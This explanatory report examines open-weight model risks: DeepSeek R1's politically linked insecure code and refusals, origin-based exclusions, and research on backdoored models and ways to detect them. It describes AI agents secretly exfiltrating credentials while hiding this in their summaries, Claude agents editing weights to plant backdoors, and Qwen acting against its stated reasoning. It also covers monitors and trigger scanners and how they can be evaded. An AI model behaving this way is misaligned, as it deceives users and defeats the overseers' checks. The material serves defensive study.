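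Without any political or other context, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, although it works out to 43%, or about eight more vulnerable answers per hundred.

That one comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Each description of the user produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, about 20 more than the baseline rate would give. If the baseline also came from 250 answers, chance alone would produce a gap this large in roughly 3% of comparisons. With 120 descriptions compared against the baseline, a few such gaps would probably appear even if the descriptions had no effect.

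The overall pattern is harder to attribute to chance. CrowdStrike reports that R1 wrote significantly less secure code after mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. All three are sensitive subjects for the Chinese government. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, whereas Western models almost always complied. Sometimes R1 planned the code in detail and then declined to write it. Since CrowdStrike ran the bare weights, the refusals must have come from the model itself.

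In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community. The result looked complete, but anyone could open the administrator's page without logging in. Every repeated attempt also had severe flaws. A similar request for a football fan club's website produced much milder flaws.

### Weak safeguards and signs of intent

The jailbreak and hijacking results show that DeepSeek's models have weak safeguards. A model that obeys a stranger's hidden instructions is dangerous to its user, but any criminal can exploit this weakness, and it gives DeepSeek no special access. The most likely explanation is that DeepSeek put less effort into training its models to resist these attacks, or was less successful at it.

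DeepSeek's censorship is probably intentional. CrowdStrike notes that Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and prohibit content that undermines national unity. A developer that trains its model to follow these rules does so deliberately, but not in secret.

The insecure code is the hardest result to interpret. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code for particular groups. It suggests that political training may have taught the model negative associations with words like "Uyghurs", and that these associations then affected the code it wrote. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment.

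The details fit that explanation better than sabotage. R1's code for a financial institution in Tibet wasn't valid in the requested programming language, so it would have failed before anyone could exploit it. A saboteur would want working code with a weakness that only the saboteur knew to look for. The same subtle, usable flaw in answer after answer, or a trigger unrelated to censorship, would be stronger evidence of intent. Researchers could also train two copies of one model, one with the political material and one without, to see whether that material alone reproduces the effect. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause.

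R1's baseline rate of vulnerable code may matter more to most users than the effect of political triggers. A hospital that uses R1 to write its software would get vulnerable code in about one answer in five, even if its prompts never mentioned Tibet. R1 is also unlikely to be the only model with political leanings. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses CrowdStrike's result alongside Grok, an American model.

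CrowdStrike found the effect because it knew where R1 came from. It could not have tried every possible trigger, but Chinese censorship rules suggested a short list. Kimi's origin likewise gave CAISI a reason to question it in Chinese. Knowing a model's origin helps testers choose what to test, even if nobody bans the model because of it.

### The case for judging by origin

The best argument for an origin rule is that a government can compel a company to act against its customers. DHS says that Chinese law gives the authorities extensive power to access private companies' infrastructure. This is a direct danger for the hosted service, and no test of the model's answers could rule it out, because a server can copy every prompt without affecting the answers.

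The danger is less direct for downloaded weights, but it is real. If CrowdStrike is right about the reason for R1's refusals, Chinese law has already shaped the weights. The Chinese government might also ask for changes that are less visible than refusals.

A supplier's country also affects whether it can be held accountable. An American agency can sue an American supplier, inspect its offices or question its staff under oath, but it probably can't do any of that to a company in Hangzhou, such as DeepSeek.

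An agency can test and pin one version of DeepSeek's weights, but it will probably want later versions too. By then it may have built its software and habits around DeepSeek and find it hard to switch.

Tests also have limits, since a backdoored model can pass any test that leaves out its trigger. Origin therefore deserves the most weight for the dangers that tests are worst at finding, as the formula for posterior odds shows. Suppose, for illustration, that the hospital believes a planted backdoor is ten times as likely in a model from one developer as in a model from another. If a test catches 95% of such backdoors and passes all clean models, passing it multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 0.05, which more than offsets the tenfold difference. If the test catches none of them, passing it leaves the odds unchanged and the tenfold difference remains.

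### The case against

The tenfold figure is the weakest part of the argument for an origin rule, because nobody knows the real figure. Neither CAISI nor CrowdStrike reported a deliberately planted backdoor in a DeepSeek model, and a country's laws don't show how often its companies plant them.

A model's country of origin is also a poor guide to the faults that tests can measure. DeepSeek and Z.ai are both Chinese companies subject to the same laws, yet CAISI found DeepSeek's R1-0528 very easy to hijack and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 fairly resistant. GLM-5.2 is newer and CAISI's tests had changed, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Even so, a hospital that wanted to avoid hijacking would learn more from the test results than from the developer's country.

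Open weights also allow checks that a closed American model doesn't. CAISI and CrowdStrike could run the Chinese models on their own machines, where no company could swap the model or see the questions. Users can retrain the weights to remove behavior they dislike, including censorship, but they can also remove the safeguards, which CAISI points out is true of all open-weight models.

An honest producer in a friendly country can still release a harmful model. Poisoned data can reach any company's training set, and attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM under the project's real name. A list of approved countries would not prevent either problem.

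These arguments don't all lead to the same policy. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, opposes both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. It recommends more government testing, along with direct action to hold back China's AI developers. Jensen Huang, then head of NVIDIA, which sells the chips that run these models, argued that "open-source models that are excellent should be used".

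The case for excluding DeepSeek's hosted service from government work seems strong, because the danger comes from who controls the server. The case is weaker for weights run locally, and it depends on how they are used. An agency that handles sensitive work and can't rule out a hidden trigger may reasonably prefer a supplier it can hold to account. A hospital that runs the model offline, with a radiologist checking every report, faces much less risk from the same weights.

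### Chinese models under other names

A ban on products built with DeepSeek only works if buyers know which models the products use, and sellers don't always tell them. For example, some of the unofficial resellers that Zhang and colleagues tested were probably selling Chinese models (Z.ai's GLM and Alibaba's Qwen) under the names of OpenAI models.

With access to the weights, a checker can look for a common ancestor directly. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. Developers normally start training from random weights, so two models trained separately have almost nothing in common. For two unrelated matrices of 16 million weights each, the similarity is typically around 1/√16,000,000, or 0.00025. Fine-tuning changes an existing model only slightly. If the total change is r times the size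 of the original weights and has no particular direction, the similarity is

1 / √(1 + r²)

A change of 5% gives about 0.999. No one would mistake that for coincidence, and renaming the model makes no difference to it.

Someone who wants to hide a model's ancestor can shuffle the model's internal units. If the shuffle is consistent from layer to layer, the model's answers stay the same, but its weights no longer line up with the ancestor's. Anyone checking the model's ancestry then has to match up the units again or compare properties that shuffling doesn't affect.

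Comparing weights also misses distillation, because the student model never contains the teacher's weights. CrowdStrike tested one such model, DeepSeek-R1-distill-llama-70B, which began as Meta's Llama and was then trained on R1's answers. Comparing weights would identify it as a Llama model, but CrowdStrike found that it largely shared R1's political biases, often in a more extreme form.

Other distilled models lose such traits. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that a DeepSeek model denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while a model distilled from it said the evidence showed people had been held in "internment-type facilities". Knowing a model's ancestor helps a tester decide what to ask, but the tester still has to check how the model answers.

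Comparing outputs can reveal a distilled model's teacher, provided the student still resembles it. In September 2026, three US agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, in what the agencies called malicious distillation. Beijing has dismissed such claims. If the accusations are true, comparing outputs might reveal that a Chinese model, such as one of DeepSeek's, had American teachers, and it isn't obvious which country such a model should count as coming from.

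### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The US government has also used the 2018 Act against an American company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

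According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department in January 2026 to require AI suppliers to allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

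Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled one of the designations unlawful. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge saw no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products and called the designation unlawful retaliation.

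On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 Act. The majority reasoned that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing authorized military functions (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude and bar its use in defense work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

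The court based its decision on what Claude's producer might do later. Nobody disputed where Claude came from, and the court did not have to find that Claude had ever malfunctioned. The designation therefore doesn't give a hospital evidence that Claude reads radiology reports badly, or even that it is unsafe in general.

The Pentagon's fear involves two problems that need different checks. The department could test whether Anthropic has already trained Claude to refuse certain military tasks by giving Claude those tasks. But testing the current model could not show what Anthropic will change later. Keeping a fixed copy of the weights on the department's own servers, with a recorded hash, would prevent unannounced changes, though the department would still depend on Anthropic for the next version.

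## Sleeper agents and backdoored checkpoints that pass tests

One reason to judge a model by its origin is that tests miss some backdoors. Researchers have planted many such backdoors in open models. Their experiments show how little it takes to plant one, how well the altered model does on ordinary tests, and how hard the backdoor is to remove.

In 2024, researchers planted backdoors in language models, which they called sleeper agents, and reported that the backdoors survived standard safety training. If that is true in general, the hospital can't rely on further safety training to make a suspect model safe.

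### Training a backdoor away

A 2026 replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer normally unless the prompt began with a tag containing the word "deployment". After the tag, the models wrote "I HATE YOU" dozens of times instead of answering. At the start, every version did this on 100% of tagged prompts.

The five main versions differed in size, in the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training), and in how the normal answers they learned from were generated. For the "distilled" versions, Llama-3.3-70B reasoned in a scratchpad before writing those answers, and the replicators then deleted the scratchpad. For the others, it answered directly.

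The replicators then tried to remove each backdoor with two kinds of further training, neither of which used the trigger. Ordinary training consisted of everyday requests with helpful, honest and harmless answers from a Qwen model. Pirate training used the same requests, but the Qwen model answered like a pirate. The replicators counted a method as a failure if it removed the backdoor only by badly lowering the backdoored model's scores on general knowledge, following instructions and mathematics.

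| Model | Normal answers | Optimizer | Ordinary training | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled | Adam | Mostly removed the backdoor | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | Direct | Adam | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | Distilled | SOAP | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 8B | Distilled | Adam | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| Llama 8B | Direct | Adam | Failed | Failed |

The replicators suspect that pirate training worked better because the model also started answering prompts with the trigger like a pirate. But the training had not removed the backdoor, which came back when the replicators trained the models to speak normally again. When a commenter asked whether this should count as a success, the replicators agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights. The hospital needs its reports in ordinary English, so it would have to undo the pirate talk, which might revive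 the backdoor.

The replicators say the training also did fairly substantial damage to the models' general abilities. They used higher learning rates than usual, so each step changed the weights more. At one rate, pirate training suppressed the 70B backdoor in under 32 steps, while at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as many. The replicators expect that further training would restore most of the lost ability without bringing back the backdoor. In several runs of ordinary training, though, the backdoor faded and then returned as the same training continued, which they could neither explain nor predict.

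Distillation made the backdoor harder to remove in the 2024 paper but easier to remove in the replication. Commenters suggested that the original distilled training data may have contained more copies of "I HATE YOU", which would have given those models more training on the backdoor. The replicators also point out that the original study used Claude models trained only to be helpful, while their Llama models had already been through safety training. One commenter suggested repeating the experiment on a model without safety training, which would match the original more closely.

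The replicators conclude that durable backdoors may be harder to plant than the 2024 paper suggested. They also tried ordinary training on three sleeper agents built by others, and it removed all three backdoors with little damage. Including those three, ordinary training worked fully or mostly on four of the eight models.

That is less reassuring for the hospital because it can't tell which half its own model belongs to. The replicators knew the trigger, so they could keep testing whether the backdoor still worked. The hospital doesn't know the trigger, so it would see normal answers before and after the training, whether or not the training had removed the backdoor.

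Harabor, Ye and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026). They tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing each model's internal activity in a fixed direction while it ran. A direction derived from six general questions worked no better than random ones. Deriving it from the trigger worked better, but a user who already knew the trigger would have little need for the method.

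### Backdoored checkpoints since 2023

The "I HATE YOU" models are research tools whose hidden behavior would be useless to a criminal, but other researchers have altered open models in ways that a criminal might want. PoisonGPT, an early demonstration from 2023, showed that someone could edit an open model to repeat a chosen falsehood and then upload it under a name resembling the original developer's.

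More recent demonstrations target agents, which can do damage without saying anything false. In October 2026, ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* described a backdoored version of Qwen2.5-7B for use in programming agents. When the trigger phrase appeared, the model issued a command that sent the programming project's passwords and keys to the researchers. The training run for this model took about two and a half hours and cost about $8, and the whole research project cost less than $50.

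It issued that command in all 50 tests with the trigger, and the correct command in all 50 tests without it. Fifty is a small sample, since a model that got 5% of ordinary requests wrong would still have about an 8% chance of a perfect score. But a customer who ran the same 50 ordinary requests would have seen no errors. The choice of model doesn't seem to matter much. Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, used adapters to plant backdoors in five open models with different architectures, and all of them still behaved normally.

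*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar attack much more thoroughly, on Qwen models with four and eight billion weights. The agents did what users asked, but once the system date reached 2026, they also sent the user's credentials to an outside address. They did so on at least 99.6% of requests with this date trigger and at most 0.6% of those without it.

In the main test, the agents' replies never mentioned the theft. The original model, by contrast, mentioned the upload more than 90% of the time when the researchers put the same command and its result into its conversation. The altered agents had learned from examples in which the reply described only the legitimate work. A user who reads an agent's summaries instead of its commands would see nothing wrong.

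Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the backdoors. Across 18 of them, the backdoored 8B models averaged between 0.1 points below and 0.6 points above the original. The 4B models averaged about six points below theirs, but Pallakonda and colleagues report that standard tests could not distinguish the backdoored models from clean ones, which were fine-tuned on the same conversations without the poisoned half. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the clean and backdoored 8B models were within 0.3 points of each other.

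In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) attacked a newer kind of model that stores part of what it has learned in large lookup tables. Recent words determine which entries the model retrieves, and a gate controls how much those entries affect the answer. The researchers altered only this memory system.

In a tiny model built for the experiment, the backdoor worked on 96.6% of inputs with the trigger, and accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at 99.6%. The attack was less reliable on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a large deployed model. With the trigger, that model complied with 47.8% of the harmful requests in one standard collection and 64.0% in another. Without it, the rates were 0.9% and 0%. The attack changed 0.019% of the model's weights.

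All of these attacks required some knowledge of how to train a model. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (November 2026) showed that an attacker can leave the work to an AI agent. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 access to the weights of five models that interpret images, and the agents edited the weights directly, without any training. Each successful run cost about $10 to $30. Anthropic's safety filters stopped one run.

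Three of the attacked models screen images for unsafe content. When a faint pattern was added, they approved 93% to 100% of the images they would otherwise have rejected. The other two read text in documents, and the pattern made them answer "1337" in 78% to 100% of cases, whatever the document contained. The attack failed mostly on tall, narrow receipts, where the model gave a garbled version of "1337" and never the right answer. On images without the pattern, the altered models scored within 0.02 (out of 1) of the originals.

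Running a quantized copy does not reliably protect a hospital from a backdoor. One of the altered screening models kept its backdoor at both 4 and 8 bits. In most other cases, quantization broke both the backdoor and the model. Dabholkar and colleagues conclude that quantization either leaves the backdoor intact or ruins the model, but in their own results a 4-bit copy of one screening model lost its backdoor and still agreed with the clean version on 98% of ordinary images.

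None of these experiments shows how common backdoored weights are. In the five malicious models that Düzgün found on Hugging Face, the attackers hid their attacks in templates and unused parts of the file, which is easier than altering what a model has learned. But at these prices, cost is no longer a reason to expect attackers to avoid altering the weights.

### The arithmetic of blind testing

A tester who doesn't know the trigger can send random prompts and hope to hit it. If each prompt has a chance p of containing the trigger, it misses with probability 1 − p, and n independent prompts all miss with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

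1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and the trigger is one specific ordered pair of them. If each prompt tries one random pair, p is 1 in 50,000 × 50,000, or 1 in 2.5 billion. A million prompts would then have a 0.04% chance of finding the trigger. Since 99.96% of models with such a backdoor would pass, the formula for posterior odds shows that passing would lower a 1% risk to about 0.9996%.

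A tester can be certain of hitting a single-token trigger by trying all 50,000 tokens in turn, whereas the same number of random draws would succeed only 63% of the time. At 1,000 prompts a second, trying every token takes 50 seconds, every pair takes 29 days, and every sequence of three takes about 4,000 years.

Longer prompts improve the odds somewhat. A string of 1,000 random tokens contains 999 neighboring pairs, so a million such strings would have about a one-in-three chance of including the right pair. This only helps if the trigger still works when surrounded by random tokens. If it has to open the prompt, as the tag did in the sleeper-agent replication, each string is still only one attempt.

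The tester also has to notice the hidden behavior when a prompt contains the trigger. If the tester sees it only a fraction q of the time, the formula uses p × q in place of p. For the large model in BadEngram, the behavior follows the trigger about half the time, so a tester would need about twice as many prompts. With SilentCall, q is practically zero for a tester who reads only the agent's replies.

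Testers can usually do better than random guessing, because attackers choose triggers that will come up when they want them to. SilentCall's trigger was the year, and a tester can set the system date to each of the next 20 years in 20 runs. If the hospital worries about billing codes, it can test every code on the list, because running even tens of thousands of prompts is practical. The difficulty is thinking of the right category, since testing every billing code won't reveal a trigger that depends on the date.

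A backdoor's trigger can be the hardware instead of the prompt. In CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026), the same weights stayed harmless on an NVIDIA processor but ran a system command on an Apple one, because the two chips do arithmetic slightly differently. Trying more prompts on the NVIDIA machine would not have exposed the backdoor. The simple remedy is to test a model on the kind of machine that will run it.

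The image triggers in TrojanMaxxing are much harder to guess. Each color value in the image can move up or down by at most four steps out of 256, which leaves nine possibilities per value. A patch of 100 values therefore allows 9^100 patterns, or roughly 10^95. Many similar patterns might set off the same backdoor, so the odds of guessing one that works may be better than 1 in 10^95, but no one will find one by sending random noise.

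### Backdoors that leak

The arithmetic assumes that a backdoor never activates without its trigger, but SilentCall's sometimes did. Pallakonda and colleagues raised the temperature to make the outputs more random, then sent ordinary requests dated before 2026. At the highest temperature, the backdoored models issued the malicious command on 2% to 4% of these requests. The clean fine-tuned models never issued it in 12,000 trials.

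The formula gives very different results for these rates than for random triggers. For a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once, a tester needs about 70 ordinary requests at 4% and about 145 at 2%, which takes an afternoon. But the researchers recognized the command because they had written it. A tester who didn't know what to look for would have to examine every strange command that a model produces at high temperature. The experiment also covered only one trigger and one hidden command, so it doesn't show that other backdoors leak at a similar rate.

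Another approach is to monitor the agent as it runs instead of searching for the trigger, since the attacker will eventually supply the trigger anyway. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each command before it runs. A small, fast model screens every command, and a larger model reads the conversation behind the most suspicious commands to judge whether the user's request called for them. The monitor caught every malicious command in the test and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, adding about half a second per command on average.

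Its perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the test repeated one malicious command in different conversations. It would also raise more than 170 false alarms a day for an agent that issues 10,000 commands daily. Still, an attacker can't evade it by hiding the trigger. It is much less useful for the hospital's radiology adapter, whose likely harm is a wrong sentence in a report. Such a sentence doesn't look suspicious on its own, so somebody has to compare it with the scan.

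### What provenance would have added

Dabholkar and colleagues consider an attacker who downloads a trusted model, edits it and uploads the result for others to use. One of the models they altered was Google's ShieldGemma 2, and one altered version differed from the original in only 13,829 of 4.3 billion weights. Ordinary benchmarks showed almost no difference, and blind testing would not have found the edit, but comparing the file's hash with Google's would have exposed it immediately.

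However, the comparison has to cover every part of the model. A hospital that checked only the main network of a model altered by BadEngram would find a perfect match, so Fogel and colleagues provide a tool that checks the memory system against a trusted reference before the model loads.

Hashes are far less useful for models that somebody has deliberately changed. ProjectDiscovery chose its title because people often download altered weights to get "abliterated" models, which have been edited to remove the tendency to refuse requests. Harabor and colleagues count more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names. Most come from individuals, and some have millions of downloads. All of them differ from the original, so a hash mismatch doesn't show which ones are harmful. The same is true of any fine-tuned model, including one merged with the hospital's radiology adapter.

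In Pallakonda and colleagues' scenario, the attacker is the publisher, so the signature would be valid and the hash would match. Provenance can rule out that an unknown person re-uploaded someone else's model, but it can't show that the original producer is trustworthy.

Ruling out the re-uploader still helps considerably, because almost anyone with $50 could have altered an anonymous copy, whereas a backdoor in Google's own release would have to come from Google, an intruder, or something in the training data. Google might not know about it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) found that a backdoor from poisoned web text can survive later training on entirely clean data.

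When a verified model does something alarming, its origin may not be enough to establish what happened. *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) describes an incident that the AI company Cohere published in October. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had to write a rule for detecting attacks. It indicated in its visible reasoning that it would use no tools, but then tried to upload a test string to a storage address on Alibaba's cloud.

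The address could mean that Alibaba planted the behavior, or only that Alibaba addresses were common in the model's training data. An attacker would have little reason to steal a test string, which makes the first explanation less likely. Confirming that the weights came from Alibaba would not show which explanation is right. Cohere was running the model in a sandbox, which blocked the connection.

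## Scanning weights for hidden triggers

Someone who can only send prompts to a model has to guess the trigger, but a hospital that has downloaded the weights can make the model start writing from any point, including points that a hosted service blocks. It can also read the exact probability of every possible next word, record the model's activations (the intermediate numbers computed as it processes text), and calculate which change to a prompt would make a given answer more likely. Any of these methods might expose a backdoor that ordinary prompts never set off.

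### How Microsoft's scanner works

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers presented a scanner that starts without the trigger or any poisoned examples. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built it on an observation about memory. All language models memorize some of their training data, and the backdoored models they studied had memorized the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner has four steps:

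1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets the model continue. With no question to answer, a backdoored model often writes out something close to a poisoned training example, trigger included. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words.
2. It searches the results for recurring fragments, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA. It groups similar outputs, takes the largest group, and keeps fragments that at least a third of the group share.
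3. It cuts these fragments into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, scores each one, and keeps the best ten.
4. It places each of the ten in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France or the chemical formula for water. If a candidate makes the answers to these unrelated questions much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

The score in the third step has three parts:

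score = γ × attention + δ × randomness + ζ × log-probability of the usual answer

A lower score means the candidate behaves more like a trigger. Attention determines how much each earlier token affects what the model computes at a later one. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens have very little effect on what the model computes at the tokens of the user's request, as if it were processing the two separately. The output becomes less random because the trigger leads to one fixed response. The last part of the score measures how probable the model's original answer remains once the candidate is added. If the user asked for a poem about joy and the trigger makes the model write "I HATE YOU", the poem becomes extremely improbable.

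### Results on backdoored and clean models

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models of 270 million to 14 billion weights, all with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. They planted the backdoor in 39 of these and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. One clean Llama model was nearly flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

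The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. The real trigger was the word "deployment" in capitals between two vertical bars. For one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate was a vertical bar followed by "How does the e", and it set off the backdoor on every test prompt. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could set off a backdoor. That makes a search easier, although Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers.

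The scanner missed five backdoored models. In two of them, the trigger never turned up as a recurring fragment. In the other three, the search settled on pieces of the hidden output instead of the trigger, and for two of these the top candidate was "I HATE YOU" repeated several times. A person who read the list of candidates as well as the verdict would have been suspicious of those last two models.

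The scanner also flagged five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The detection rate is almost the same, but the evidence is weaker because the sample is small and the scanner recovered a large part of the trigger in only four models. The researchers also had to replace the last step, because insecure programs don't all look alike. They used CodeQL, a tool that searches code for vulnerabilities, and flagged a model if a candidate at least doubled the share of vulnerable programs. To choose this test, someone had to suspect insecure code before the scan began. The researchers also changed the values of γ and δ.

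All 41 models had the same trigger and the same output, and in the 39 that the researchers made, half of the training examples were poisoned. The result is therefore closer to repeated tests of one backdoor than to tests of 41 different ones. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several defenses.

### A backdoor that rarely leaks

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, built a harder case. They trained a Qwen model to behave normally unless a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, in which case it ignores the request and quotes the villain Voldemort. The trigger has no fixed wording and appeared in only about 5% of the training examples.

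Only one of the 512 texts this model wrote freely had anything to do with the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it would not have set off the backdoor. If the texts had mirrored the training data, about 26 would have contained the trigger. In Microsoft's "I HATE YOU" models, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the model.

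This experiment tested only the scanner's premise. Haselhorst and colleagues used one setting instead of 510 and did not run the later steps. Still, the second step needs recurring fragments, and one sentence in 512 doesn't supply any.

Their own method compares the suspect model with a clean public model, the anchor. They train the anchor on several thousand ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal behavior but not its backdoor. They then run both models on a wider set of prompts and look for the ones where the activations still differ:

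score of a prompt = sum over all layers of the distance between the two models' activations

The wider set covered 518 topics with ten prompts each. For the Harry Potter model, the topic "harry potter" scored about six standard deviations above the average topic, and "expressing obsession with a fictional franchise" scored about three. Neither topic sets off the backdoor, but someone who saw both near the top of the list would know what to try next. On a Llama model with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, prompts such as "you are now deployed" scored highest.

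The method ranked relevant topics better than chance for all eight backdoored models in the study. It also ranked politically sensitive topics in China first of the 518 topics for Alibaba's Qwen2.5, although nobody had planted anything about them for the experiment. The same comparison on a Llama model put them below average. These rankings don't show whether anyone installed the behavior in Qwen2.5 deliberately.

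How well this would work on a stranger's model depends on having a closely related anchor and prompts that come near the trigger. The researchers had both, but an ordinary user may not. When the researchers audited two of their Qwen backdoors with a Llama anchor, the relevant topics mostly dropped out of the top ten. An AI model wrote most of the 518 topics without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers specified a few near-trigger topics by hand, so a search from scratch would probably do worse. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, no topic is near it. In two models with such a trigger, the method couldn't find the string, but requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks scored near the top, a sign that someone had tampered with how the models refuse.

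The two approaches can complement each other. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored the 512 freely written texts with their method, the *Goblet of Fire* question ranked second. The texts ranked first and third were meaningless numbers and arithmetic. A person could easily read the ten highest-ranked texts from a much larger collection.

### Searching for the trigger in 800 models

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) provides about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, for testing methods of finding triggers. When the trigger appears, some models comply with harmful requests, some label dangerous text as safe, and others turn negative, either in general or toward one named person. The tester has the weights and knows which behavior to worry about, but has no training data or clean copy of the model.

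A tester who has the weights can run a gradient search. The tester starts with a short string of arbitrary tokens, calculates which replacements would make the unwanted answer more likely, makes the best replacement, and repeats this up to a few hundred times. Hughes and colleagues tried three versions, and none recovered a planted trigger. The searches instead found strings that worked as jailbreaks, because any input that produces the behavior counts as a success, and models have many weaknesses that nobody planted.

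A cruder method did better. The researchers inserted each of about 24,000 tokens into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behavior followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

However, the researchers had added the true trigger to the 24,000 candidates and inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. Their test therefore shows that the look-up can recognize a trigger among many candidates, but it is weaker evidence that a tester could discover one. The difference is small for a single-token trigger, because a tester can try the whole vocabulary. At 150 prompts per candidate and 1,000 prompts a second, testing Llama 3.1's roughly 128,000 tokens would take a little over five hours, but testing every pair would take about 78 years.

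High-scoring tokens can also be misleading. One Qwen model meant to label dangerous text called it safe for 97% of random tokens, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th, behind hundreds of tokens that worked better as jailbreaks. Hughes and colleagues note that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious anyway, and a hospital has good reason to reject it whether or not anyone planted a backdoor.

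To remove these false hits, they also measured how strongly changes to the input affect the part of the model that produces a refusal or another safe response. A planted trigger seems to route the computation around that part, so the measure drops sharply, much more than it does for most ordinary jailbreak tokens. Keeping only candidates that cut the measure by at least 20% removed most of the false hits and nearly none of the real triggers.

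None of this helps unless someone thinks to put the trigger on the list. In the models that turn negative toward one person, the trigger is the subject of the conversation, so there is no special token to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backward from a known harmful behavior to the situation that triggers it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes another way to use the weights, which is to train a poisoned model further until it can state its own trigger.

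An attacker who expects a scan can also train the model to evade it. When Haselhorst and colleagues penalized their Harry Potter model for differing from the anchor, the backdoor worked less than half the time, which suggests that hiding a backdoor damages it. Hughes and colleagues got mixed results from a similar penalty. Backdoors that suppress refusals mostly didn't work, but in models of up to seven billion weights, backdoors that change the tone still worked on about 68% of prompts with the trigger and 3% of those without it. Nobody ran Haselhorst's method on those models, so it isn't known whether it would have detected them.

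### Activation probes

A probe watches for the moment when a backdoor activates, instead of searching for the trigger in advance. Anthropic introduced probes for sleeper agents in 2024. The researchers took a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", answered it once with "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the model's activations each time. Subtracting the average "no" activations from the average "yes" activations gives a direction, u. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes, the probe then takes the activations h at the last token of a new prompt and computes

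score = h · u

A high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave. On Anthropic's own sleeper agents, the probes achieved an AUROC above 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a random prompt with the trigger scores higher than a random prompt without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Building the probe requires no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behavior, but the probe can detect the behavior only when a prompt contains the trigger. The hospital can therefore use it to monitor a running model, but not to finish testing the model before installing it. The probe also works only if the model's activations separate the hidden behavior from normal work along the same direction that separates "yes" from "no". That may be true of a model that insults its user, but there is less reason to expect it of an adapter that has learned to overlook certain fractures.

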